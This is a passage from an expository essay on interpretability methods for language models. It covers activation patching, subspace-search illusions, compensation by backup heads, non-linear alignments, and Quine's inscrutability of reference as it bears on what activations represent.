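*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) comes closest to a speaker swap. It assigns different identities to the assistant in the system message, patches attention or MLP layers from one identity's run into another's, and scores answers to multiple-choice questions. One analysis counts how often the patch makes the model choose a correct answer that only the source identity had given. The identity changes while the assistant's place in the template stays the same. But the patch could succeed by transferring the source run's answer without its identity, and answers to general knowledge questions don't show which identity the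 model represents as the speaker.

No published study appears to have swapped the speaker while holding the role fixed and then tested whether facts about that speaker follow. The list experiments suggest how to do it. In this invented base text, the assistant plays Dan and the user plays Ann:

"Ann lives in Norway. Bob lives in Chile. Eve lives in Kenya. Dan lives in Japan."

The user asks "Where do you live?", and the unpatched answer is "Japan". In the source text, the assistant plays Bob and the user plays Eve:

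"Bob lives in Egypt. Eve lives in India. Dan lives in Peru. Ann lives in Italy."

The experimenter patches the activation at the last token before the answer, in a layer before retrieval. The source ends with either "Where do you live?", which is about Bob, or "Where do I live?", which is about Eve.

| What the activation carries | Source asks "Where do you live?" | Source asks "Where do I live?" |
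|---|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses | Japan | Japan |
| The individual | Chile | Kenya |
| The role of assistant or user | Japan | Norway |
| A place in the list | Norway | Chile |
| The finished answer | Egypt | India |

The first version is the missing swap, because the question in both runs is about whoever fills the assistant's turns, and the runs differ only in who that is. If the activation represents the role, the swap should change nothing. It would also change nothing if the model didn't use the site, so the second version is needed to distinguish these two cases.

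Answers of "Chile" and "Kenya" would show that the activation identifies the person playing the part, or at least that person's name. They would not show whether the Assistant persists while the model plays Dan. To test that, an experimenter could change a preference inside the model during the roleplay, end the roleplay, and ask the Assistant about the same preference. The change would have to leave no trace in the conversation's text, since the model could otherwise get the answer from there.

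## Experimental faults that imitate a verdict

In the speaker swap proposed above, the answer "Chile" would support the entity reading, but the patch might produce it by activating a part of the network that the model does not normally use for such questions. The answer "Japan" would support the role reading, but it might persist because another component compensated for the change. Further controls can detect or remove such faults.

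### A patch that activates a dormant pathway

DAS searches for a subspace in which a swap produces the predicted output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that DAS can find such a subspace even at a site that contributes almost nothing to the task. This happens when the subspace combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one. The activation differs between the base and source runs along the disconnected direction, but this difference does not affect later layers. A change along the dormant direction would affect later layers, but the activation along it is the same in both runs. Swapping along either direction alone therefore has no effect.

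Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, the first disconnected and the second dormant. It is (−1, 0) in the base run, where Ann is the captain, and (1, 0) in the source run, where Bob is. Later layers ignore the first number, but would answer "Bob" if the second rose to 1. The experimenter swaps the activation's value along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71):

1. The value along the diagonal is −0.71 in the base run and 0.71 in the source run, a difference of 1.41.
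2. The swap adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), which is (1, 1), to the base activation.
3. The result is (0, 1), and the model answers "Bob".

| What the patch replaces | Patched activation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | Ann |
| The first number | (1, 0) | Ann |
| The second number | (−1, 0) | Ann |
| The value along the diagonal | (0, 1) | Bob |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | Ann |

The swap turned a difference in the first number into a change in the second, which never varies in a normal run. The last row is a check, because if the model used the diagonal direction to represent the captain, replacing the whole activation should also have produced "Bob".

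MLPs are especially prone to this problem. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden values but outputs only 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation cannot affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the effect on the sentences about John and Mary. Wang and colleagues had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a single direction that carries this position, first in that MLP and then in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much of "Mary"'s lead over "John" each patch removed on average, and how often the model then answered "John".

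| What the patch replaces | Lead removed | Answer "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP removed almost half of the lead, although replacing the whole MLP activation slightly increased it. In the residual stream, the three patches had broadly similar effects. (No direction there is disconnected from every later component, so for this site "disconnected" means that three of the heads that copy names ignore it.)

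Makelov and colleagues also ran the search on an MLP with random weights, adding only the effect of the patch to the real MLP's output. The search found a direction with an even larger effect than the original. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the direction's existence depends on the MLP's position in the network, between the heads that send the signal and those that receive it.

### The reply and where the dispute stands

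In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They think such directions reflect how networks distribute information. They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a poor test, because a good direction can fail it.

Wu and colleagues use a tiny network that Makelov and colleagues introduced. It turns an input *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals *x*. Both groups agree that the third value carries the signal. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping that value changes the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part of that value's direction, the swap changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20 per cent of the original change.

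But this result depends on the length of the direction. Removing a part shortens the direction, and the calculation does not restore its length. Restoring it removes the loss in this example, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the loss larger. The hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5 again. The supposedly illusory direction, the diagonal through the first two values, also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the test cannot distinguish it from the good direction in this network.

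The boundary between components distinguishes them. Suppose the first two values belong to an MLP and the third to the residual stream, which bypasses it. Swapping the whole MLP then leaves the output at 1, while swapping along the diagonal gives 5. The dispute is partly about whether an MLP is a meaningful unit of explanation. Makelov and colleagues think it is, because MLPs and attention heads seem to serve different functions, but they accept that the label "illusory" would be harder to justify if one could freely mix the activations of MLPs and attention heads.

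The objections to the experiments are stronger. Wu and colleagues treat the 4.2 per cent in the table as a failure to find the place at all, because GPT-2 small completes about 91 per cent of the sentences correctly. Anyone who judged the MLP direction by IIA would have rejected it without further tests. Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts in GPT-2 XL, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A direction trained on one pair may only return that source's answer.

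The whole-activation check does not depend on whether "illusion" is the right word. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares learned edits with whole-activation patches at the same site, and notes that even the accepted direction in the residual stream has a larger effect than patching the whole activation (140.7 against 123.6 per cent). This is a reason for caution about the size of any learned effect, because the search selects directions with large effects. A gap between the two effects does not prove that there is a dormant pathway, because a component could contain two real signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely as a general explanation, since it would have to hold for almost every MLP between two communicating components.

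They recommend searching in the residual stream and checking which components write to the direction found. Another precaution is to choose subspaces by a criterion other than the size of the patching effect. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces whose contents are nearly independent of each other. In the two-number example, this criterion would rule out the diagonal, because the value along it always matches the value along the other diagonal.

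### States that no text produces

The model also never produces the patched activation (0, 1) by itself. This can happen even when later layers use every part of the activation. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0), the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). Replacing the first number of the base gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the axes avoids this problem for every possible swap.

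They then tested three methods in language models: average-difference vectors like those of Feng and Steinhardt, activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder, and swaps found by a version of DAS. All three produced activations that were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other.

Such a divergence may be harmless, since it cannot affect the answer if later layers don't use the difference. A test for parts may even require an unusual state, since a Paris that is in Japan but still French-speaking matches no city in the training data. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being tested. A swap that works in an unnatural way can still show that a site can control the answer, but it is poor evidence of how the model normally finds the answer.

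A small network built to show how an intervention can mislead has three hidden units and assigns inputs to class A or class B. Adding the average difference between the classes made the network classify both class B examples as class A, as an experimenter would hope. For one of them, though, the whole effect came from a hidden unit that was inactive for every natural input. Moving the altered activation back into the range of natural class A activations removed the effect.

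A side effect can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same edit produced the expected answer, A, in some contexts but a third answer, C, in others, where the unedited network would not have chosen C. In the captain example, an experimenter who asked only about possessions could miss a side effect that appears in questions about nationality.

Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS to keep patched activations closer to natural ones. For example, if a swap should produce a state in which Bob is the captain and the question is about possessions, the penalty measures how far the patched activation is from the average activation in real texts with those two properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence from natural activations without lowering IIA.

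Training on the penalty alone, using artificial data with ten classes, reduced the divergence from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007, while IIA was above 0.99 with both methods. Divergence here is the earth mover's distance, the average distance that one set of points must move to match another. Lower divergence was associated with better results on classes left out of training, and divergence accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in those results.

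Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the distance does not guarantee that dormant pathways stay inactive, and they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless. Checking the size of the edit is not enough either. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a learned swap can activate a dormant pathway even though it never moves an activation further than replacing the whole activation would. Replacing the whole activation at least inserts a state that the model produced on some text, although its combination with the rest of the base run may still be new.

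### Components that make up for a missing one

Ablation can produce the opposite error, making a component look unused when the model relies on it. In an invented example, an attention head identifies the captain and adds 4 to the score of "kite". A later component subtracts 1 whenever the head is active, and a backup head adds 2.5 only when the first head is missing. Ablating the first head therefore lowers the score by only 0.5.

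| What the experimenter removes | Head | Counterweight | Backup | Score of "kite" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| The head | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The backup | 4 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| The head and the backup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The head, with later components held at their normal values | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Removing the head lowers the score by only 0.5, and removing the backup doesn't change it, but removing both reduces it to zero. In the last row, removing the head while holding the later components fixed lowers the score by 4, which is the head's own contribution. The compensation is 3.5, the difference between the scores of 2.5 and −1. The backup provides 2.5 of it and the counterweight provides 1.

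*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both effects in Pythia-410M after removing, one at a time, ten retrieval heads (heads that fetch information from earlier in the text). The backup response grew as more heads were removed. Copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the scores of words the model is about to copy, became less active and had almost stopped suppressing them by the tenth removal. Blocking only the direct path from the retrieval heads to selected later heads did not reproduce the backup response, so a control that blocks a single path can miss it.

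The amount of compensation varies between models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removes the five heads that most strongly continue repeated text, and GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large are the extreme cases.

When a component is ablated, a later component that normally counteracts it may do so less. This can look like a repair even though nothing has taken over the ablated component's work. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers a way to study this by placing every ablation on a common scale, where a dose of 1 leaves the component's signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. Setting an activation to zero or to its average can give a different dose on every prompt, so two ablations of the same component may remove different amounts of signal. Varying the dose in small steps shows how later components respond as the signal weakens.

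*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for hidden backups by removing the known components, then measuring how much the effect of removing each other component has grown. In the invented example, the effect of removing the backup grows from 0 to 2.5. The method recovered the known backup heads for the John-and-Mary sentences in GPT-2 small, and the paper also applies it to eight models outside the GPT-2 family.

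Interchange interventions avoid part of the problem because they replace the head's signal instead of removing it. If the head now supports "drum", a backup that responds to a missing signal may stay inactive. But a compensating component may also respond to an unusual signal, so an unchanged answer still needs to be checked with a patch that covers the likely backups.

### Dependence on the site and the measure

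A verdict that is correct at one site can be wrong at the next. Wu and colleagues used DAS on the last token of the John-and-Mary sentences to trace where the repeated name appeared in the text. IIA rose from about 11 per cent at the start of layer 8 to about 70 per cent at its end. From layer 9 on, they could find the correct name at the same token. An experimenter who tested only layer 8 would report a role, in the sense of a place in the text, while one who tested only a later layer would report a name. Because the name is also the answer, the later result could be just a copied answer.

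At the word "captain", the lowest layers can encode little more than the word itself, while higher layers encode information about the office of captain.

The result also depends on the size of the site. Searching any single attention head in layer 8 gave an IIA of 0, and searching the two most important heads together gave less than 20 per cent. The combined output of all the heads in that layer reached about 48 per cent. Testing the heads one by one would have suggested that none of them carried the place.

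The choice of measure can change the verdict even when the patched site stays the same. In the unpatched sentences, "Mary" leads "John" by about 3.5 logits on average, which makes "Mary" about 33 times as likely. The MLP patch removed 46.7 per cent of this lead, but the remaining 1.9 or so still makes "Mary" more than six times as likely, so the top answer rarely changes.

Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the lead because several components usually share a signal. They think a component that removes half of the lead matters, since three like it would reverse the answer. Wu and colleagues object that a large percentage can describe a trivial change. If "Mary" and "John" share all the probability and a patch lowers "Mary" from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the lead but barely changes behaviour.

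A patch that destroyed all information about the names and left the model with no preference would remove exactly 100 per cent of the lead. Values below that can therefore reflect damage as well as a partial transfer of the source's information. An average above 100 per cent does not show that the answer changed in every case. Replacing the whole residual stream removed 123.6 per cent of the lead on average, but only 54.8 per cent of the answers became "John".

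It helps to report both the top answers and the score of each candidate answer. In the captain test, if the score of "kite" rises relative to "drum", "lamp" and unrelated objects, that supports the role reading, even if "flute" remains the top answer. If the score of "flute" falls with no such rise, damage is a better explanation. The experimenter should also choose the layer on one set of pairs and report the result on another, because a search over many sites is likely to find one that fits the preferred reading by chance.

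### Which reading each fault favours

When a subspace search activates a dormant pathway, the false result supports whichever reading supplied the training targets. In GPT-2 small, the targets specified a position, so the false result looked like evidence for a role. If the targets had specified the country of a city, it would have looked like evidence for a part. Subspace swaps also bias results towards part readings over entity readings in general, because they can change one attribute alone even if the model never separates it from the others. Patching the whole activation avoids creating a false separation, but it also cannot reveal a real one.

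Compensation biases ablation tests against the reading whose components have backups. If the model has a backup for the captaincy but not for Ann's name, ablating each in turn will make the name look necessary and the role look unused. The choice of site biases results more predictably. Low layers at a name favour the part reading because they contain mainly information about the word. Just before retrieval, the last token favours a role reading in short lists, where models rely on position. After retrieval, the same token may contain a person's name because the name is the answer, and this can look like evidence for an entity.

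When a score compares only two names, anything that weakens the first counts in favour of the reading that predicts the second. If the text includes a third and fourth person, such damage no longer favours one particular reading.

### Beyond the prompts tested

Even an experiment without these faults tests only certain inputs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal as an example. If changing an activation makes a model refuse more often, the experiment supports the claim that the change affects refusal under the tested conditions, but does not show that it will work against new ways of tricking the model.

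The same limits apply to the captain example. Suppose IIA is 0.9 on a thousand pairs of short texts about captains, doctors and bakers. This supports the claim that, in texts like these, replacing the activation usually has the same effect as replacing the role. It doesn't show that the site represents the role of captain in a novel, which may never use the word "captain", or that it represents roles other than these three.

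How far a result generalizes depends on what the test varied. Makelov and colleagues tested their learned directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording. When they trained on only two names, the directions worked considerably better on the training sentences than on the full range of sentences. If they had tested only on those two names, they would have overestimated how well the directions generalized.

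An experimenter can extend the claim by changing one condition at a time, for example testing longer texts, then other offices, then ordinary prose. A failure in longer texts may mean that the model has switched from the role to the person's name, as it can in the middle of a long list.

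## Readings that no intervention can tell apart

An experiment that avoids all of these faults can still support several readings, because more than one high-level causal model can pass every swap. Sometimes the models agree only on the chosen test inputs, and a new input can distinguish them. In other cases, no intervention on the network can.

### Many perfect explanations of one small network

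Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for a nearly exhaustive search for explanations. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms can compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is true and whether at least one is false, then whether both conditions hold. Another checks whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, then whether either condition holds.

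Both algorithms passed, and Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways to assign the algorithms' intermediate steps to neurons with an IIA of 1. A larger sample would not have ruled any out, since two true-or-false inputs allow only 16 combinations of base and source. In a second search, they looked for sub-networks that compute XOR by themselves and interpreted each neuron as a logical operation. They found 85 sub-networks that compute XOR perfectly, with a total of 45,543 interpretations, or about 536 each.

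The median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 3,700 in networks with five. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four operations.

Some of these explanations do not seriously conflict. In another XOR network, either of two neurons can serve as "at least one input is true". The network may compute this twice, so both locations could be correct, although Méloux and colleagues count them as incompatible explanations. The same network also has a neuron that stands for "at least one input is false" in one perfect explanation and "both inputs are true" in another. These two explanations use the same neurons and differ only in which activations count as "true".

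### Alignments that do the computing

DAS allows a rotation of the activation before the swap, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the recoding to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment can use any reversible recoding of each layer. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

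1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No layer gives two different inputs the same activation.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

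The proof works roughly as follows. By the second assumption, an activation identifies its input exactly, so a recoding can put the value of the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and everything else about the input in the others. A swap then combines the value from one input with the rest of another, and often no input produces that combination. When none does, the recoding can map the combination to an activation that makes the later layers give the predicted output. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

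Even discriminating pairs don't distinguish the readings here. In the captain example, one recoding could make the network answer "drum", as the entity reading predicts, and another could make it answer "kite", as the role reading predicts. Each reading would then score perfectly under its own alignment.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such recodings, using small reversible neural networks in place of the rotation. On the task of judging whether two pairs have the same relation, the recodings reached an IIA of over 80 per cent on a network with random weights. The next test used sentences like those about John and Mary, and an algorithm with one variable, whether the giver is named first or second. Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do this task, reached an IIA of about 100 per cent. These models do not meet the fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the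 cases the proof covers.

The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex recoding scored close to 100 per cent throughout training, including before the first step, while a rotation did so only in the fully trained model.

The theorem does not guarantee that a search will find the recoding or that the recoding will work on new inputs. For an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object in the first pair, IIA stayed at about 50 per cent. The recoding could fit over 99 per cent of 1,000 training swaps, but it could not fit a training set of 1.28 million.

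Sutter and colleagues ran a further test on the sentences that is more useful for designing experiments. The original test sentences were new, but their names could also occur in training. When the test used entirely different names, the recoding failed on the random network but still worked perfectly on the trained one, where a rotation also worked reasonably well. Holding out whole entities therefore exposed a false alignment that holding out sentences had missed.

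### What linear alignments and random networks can justify

The theorem does not apply if alignments must be linear, as rotations are. Most of the experiments described so far used rotations, added vectors or whole activations, so the theorem does not directly undermine them. But requiring linearity needs a better justification than avoiding an awkward result.

One justification for focusing on linear alignments is that attention heads and MLPs start by multiplying the activation by a matrix, so they can read information along a direction in a single step. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, add that an algorithm is more likely to predict behaviour on new inputs if its variables match the form in which the network handles information. They suggest that this could partly justify the focus.

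Linear alignments can still miss a real variable. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length, though they knew of no similar case in a large pretrained language model. A linear search can also succeed too easily. Sutter and colleagues found that the IIA of a linear alignment was sometimes higher than the network's accuracy on the task, which suggests that the alignment itself had learned part of the task.

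Another safeguard is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. If an interpretability method finds a captain in that network, the result is a false positive. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions.

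If the trained network scores clearly higher, the result depends on something it learned. But Méloux and colleagues call this "a very low bar". A site that stores only the name "Ann" could score higher than its random counterpart when the experimenter tests the entity reading, because the name and entity readings share many predictions. Choosing between them still requires discriminating pairs and an alignment that cannot produce whichever answer the experimenter wants.

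### A perfect score for the wrong cause

A simple alignment can also mislead. Suppose a network copies its first input to a hidden unit, copies the hidden unit to its output, and ignores its second input. If the two inputs are equal in every test, an account in which the second input sets the hidden unit, and the hidden unit sets the output, predicts the correct output for every test and every swap at the hidden unit. This account is a valid causal abstraction on these inputs, but it is wrong about which input the network uses.

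The account predicts the output correctly for the inputs tested, because the two inputs are always equal. But people usually study a mechanism to predict what it will do on other inputs. If the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the account predicts 0 but the network outputs 1. Adding the condition "when the inputs are equal" would prevent this false prediction, but the account would still name the wrong cause.

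The experimenter can easily break this tie by changing one input and leaving the other alone. But in general, a set of tests is not guaranteed to have broken every such tie. For any finite set of inputs, one can construct another network that behaves identically on all of them and differently on a new one.

### Renaming the values of a variable

No new input could show whether the neuron stands for "at least one input is false" or "both inputs are true", because each is the negation of the other. The same problem arises for any variable and its negation.

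Let a high-level causal model have one variable. On an input *x*, the variable has the value *v*(*x*), and a rule *r* combines this value with an input to give an output. For a base *b* and a source *s*, the model predicts

*r*(*v*(*s*), *b*)

Now rename the values with a one-to-one function π, so that every value gets a new name and no two values share one. Adjust the rule so that it first undoes the renaming:

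*v*′(*x*) = π(*v*(*x*))

*r*′(*u*, *x*) = *r*(π⁻¹(*u*), *x*)

The renamed model then predicts

*r*′(*v*′(*s*), *b*) = *r*(π⁻¹(π(*v*(*s*))), *b*) = *r*(*v*(*s*), *b*)

which is the original prediction. Both models assign the variable to the same site, so the experimenter performs the same patch and the network gives the same output. Every match remains a match and every miss remains a miss. IIA is therefore identical on any set of pairs, however large or varied.

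The same holds for steering and ablation. If an intervention puts the site in a state that represents the value *a* in the first model, that state represents π(*a*) in the second, and both models predict the same output. Geiger and colleagues describe a more general result, in which a reversible recoding may mix several variables. Each intervention on the recoded model then corresponds to an operation on the original with the same effects, though that operation may be complicated.

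In the XOR network, π swaps "true" and "false". Méloux and colleagues deliberately excluded such swaps when they counted the interpretations of sub-networks, so the 45,543 they found differ in other ways.

For the captain example, suppose that Ann is the captain, Ben is the doctor and Cem is the baker in every base and every source. The renaming is

π(Ann) = captain, π(Ben) = doctor, π(Cem) = baker

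After the adjustment, the entity rule takes a role, converts it to the individual who always holds it, and looks that individual up in the base text as before. On these texts, this is the same as the role rule, so the entity and role readings are the same causal model with different labels.

If the experimenter adds a source text that describes the captain, and Ben is the captain, then the entity variable has the value "Ben" and the role variable "captain". A renaming would have to turn "Ben" into "doctor" for the old texts and into "captain" for the new one, which no function can do. The predictions also differ, as they did in the original captain example. One change of captain is enough to tell the two readings apart, although the experimenter needs many such pairs for a reliable result.

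Some alternative readings of a site cannot be ruled out with any text. The site might stand for the role of being Ann, which only Ann can hold, rather than for Ann the individual. No story can give that role to Ben, so no crossed design can separate the role from Ann herself. A role reading is therefore testable only if a different individual can hold the role.

### Quine's rabbits

The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that a tie of this kind affects ordinary words. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. When a rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai". The argument has six premises:

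1. The linguist's evidence consists of what speakers are disposed to say in observable circumstances.
2. Speakers agree to the one-word sentence "Gavagai" when they see a rabbit. But they see a rabbit whenever they see undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear that is still on its rabbit, and pointing at one also means pointing at the other. This evidence cannot show which of them the word refers to.
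3. The linguist could point at an ear and then a paw and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" But the question contains a local expression for "the same as", which also needs a translation.
4. The linguist can adjust that translation. If "gavagai" means "rabbit", the expression means "is the same as", and the answer is yes. If "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part", the expression can mean "belongs to the same rabbit as", and the answer is again yes. Plurals and numerals allow similar adjustments.
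5. Two complete translations therefore fit everything that speakers would say.
6. Nothing beyond these dispositions determines what a word refers to.

Quine concluded that there is no fact about whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to their undetached parts. In his later essay "Ontological Relativity", he called this the inscrutability of reference and extended it to speakers of the same language. Calvo Garzon (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, distinguishes inscrutability from Quine's claim that the translation of whole sentences is indeterminate. Calvo Garzon thinks the rabbit example supports only the inscrutability of terms.

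Like the adjusted rule in the relabelling proof, the fourth premise changes what the word stands for and compensates by reinterpreting the words that operate on it. Undetached rabbit parts also differ from the parts that earlier experiments tried to isolate, because no test can present a rabbit without them. A test can, by contrast, change a city's country while keeping its language the same.

Opponents can accept the first five premises and reject the sixth. If facts about the brain also help determine reference, two translations that agree on everything people say may not be equally correct.

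### Whether access to internal states helps

Language models are a good case for testing this reply because experimenters can record and change every activation, which gives them far more evidence than Quine's linguist had. But the relabelling proof still applies, since it covers changes to internal states as well as questions and answers. Suppose patching a site makes a model switch from answering about one rabbit to answering about a second. A defender of Quine can say that the patched site stands for the second rabbit's undetached parts, and that later layers treat all parts of the same rabbit alike. This reading predicts the same outputs as the reading on which the site stands for the rabbit itself.

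Internal evidence might still favour the simpler reading. Calvo Garzon discusses arguments by Gareth Evans and Crispin Wright that, under certain conditions, the structural simplicity of a theory of reference is evidence of its truth. Quine's alternative is more complex than the usual theory because it needs compensating adjustments. Calvo Garzon rejects these arguments and also proposes an alternative scheme that he considers just as simple as the usual one.

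Wright also suggested a criterion of psychological simplicity. Calvo Garzon accepts that this criterion could have some force if people think in a language of thought, with internal symbols that combine like words. He then considers recurrent neural networks like Jeff Elman's, which process a sentence word by word and learn to represent similar words by similar activations. If human cognition works like that, he argues, psychological simplicity favours neither theory of reference.

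Another challenge came from the philosopher Paul Churchland, who thought that neural networks could support a robust theory of meaning. He relied on a measure by Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell, which compares the distances between representations in one network with those in another. Calvo Garzon replied that the measure still allows several translations between the same two networks. The relabelling proof suggests a reason to expect this, because calling a point "rabbit part" instead of "rabbit" leaves all the distances unchanged.

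His argument about simplicity may be weaker for current language models, which appear to attach labels to individuals and use those labels to look things up. Suppose a text mentions a rabbit, its ear and its paw, and a model has one label for the rabbit and binds both parts to it. "This rabbit" would then describe the label more simply than "undetached parts of the same rabbit". If simplicity is a guide to truth, that is a reason to prefer the rabbit reading. The interventions would have revealed the structure without showing that the simpler description of it is true.

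### History, function and naturalness

According to causal theories of reference, the best known of which is Saul Kripke's, a name refers to the person at the start of the chain of uses that led to the present one. Suppose two newspapers print the sentence "Ann, the captain, is from Norway" about two different women. The two cases have different causal histories, but a model that reads only that sentence has the same activations in both, so no intervention can distinguish them.

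Causal history is less useful for the invented people in most binding experiments, since a text about them doesn't trace back to an actual person. It also doesn't settle Quine's case, because when a rabbit causes somebody to say "gavagai", its parts are causes too. Nor does it show that a model uses the activation, which interventions can test.

On other theories, including those of Fred Dretske and Karen Neander, a state represents, roughly, whatever evolution or learning gave it the function of indicating. This gives a standard for when a state is wrong, which a patch does not provide by itself. If training gave a site the function of tracking the captain, the site is wrong when it still indicates Ann after she has retired. An interchange intervention would show that later layers produce answers about Ann, but not that the answers should be about somebody else.

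Functions can be as ambiguous as test sets, though. If Ann was the captain in every training text, tracking Ann and tracking the captain would have improved the model's predictions equally. An experimenter can write new test texts in which Ann is not the captain, but cannot change the texts the model was trained on. Philosophers discuss a similar problem about frogs, which snap at small, dark, moving things. It is unclear whether evolution gave the relevant cells the function of detecting flies, food or small dark things, since these usually coincided.

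A third proposal is to prefer the more natural interpretation. Rabbits seem to be more natural objects than undetached rabbit parts, and a direction in an activation seems to be a more natural variable than the output of an elaborate recoding. This preference might therefore exclude both Quine's alternative and many of the alignments in Sutter and colleagues' theorem. Geiger and colleagues point out that it goes beyond a purely interventionist account of explanation, under which a contrived alignment is fully acceptable if it gives the right control over outputs. Naturalness also helps little with "Ann" and "the captain", since both are natural things to represent.

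### Functional accounts and generalization

Geiger and colleagues favour an account based on the state's causal role in the system. They use three conditions for a state to represent a property, such as the sameness of two facial expressions. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. Recording activations can test the first condition, and interventions can test the second.

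The third condition creates a difficulty for IIA. Suppose a network compares faces correctly except for one pair of different faces, which it treats as the same. An algorithm with that exception built in fits the network perfectly and contains no misrepresentation, so an experimenter who chose the causal model with the highest IIA would choose it. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, which is the natural description, the experimenter has to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well.

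Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem of Sutter and colleagues but don't treat it as a refutation. They agree that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some alignment exists, but not that every such claim explains much. One of their examples is a circuit with two internal variables. The first records whether the first pair of inputs matches, and the second computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies the second variable, so an ordinary swap of the first does not change the output.

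A reversible recoding can still turn this circuit into an algorithm that compares each pair separately and then compares the two results. To set the first comparison in the recoded version, the experimenter has to replace the original circuit's rule for computing the final answer. Geiger and colleagues count this as an implementation in the minimal sense, but recognize that many people would not, which they attribute to ideas about what makes a good explanation.

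Geiger and colleagues hold that a good explanation should usually predict behaviour beyond the cases already observed. If a child really compares each pair and then compares the results, she should be able to do the same with arrows once she can tell up from down. They cite work in which variables found with linear alignments helped to predict how language models behave on altered versions of a task. In one such task, the model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered version uses a different currency.

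Testing on new inputs can expose an alignment that depends on familiar names, as it did in the random Pythia network. It can also distinguish a representation of Ann from one of the captain if the new texts include a change of captain. But it cannot distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, because the two readings, with their adjusted rules, give the same prediction for every new input. Either reading is enough for predicting or controlling the model, but anyone who claims that the activation refers to rabbits needs a theory of reference to rule out the parts.
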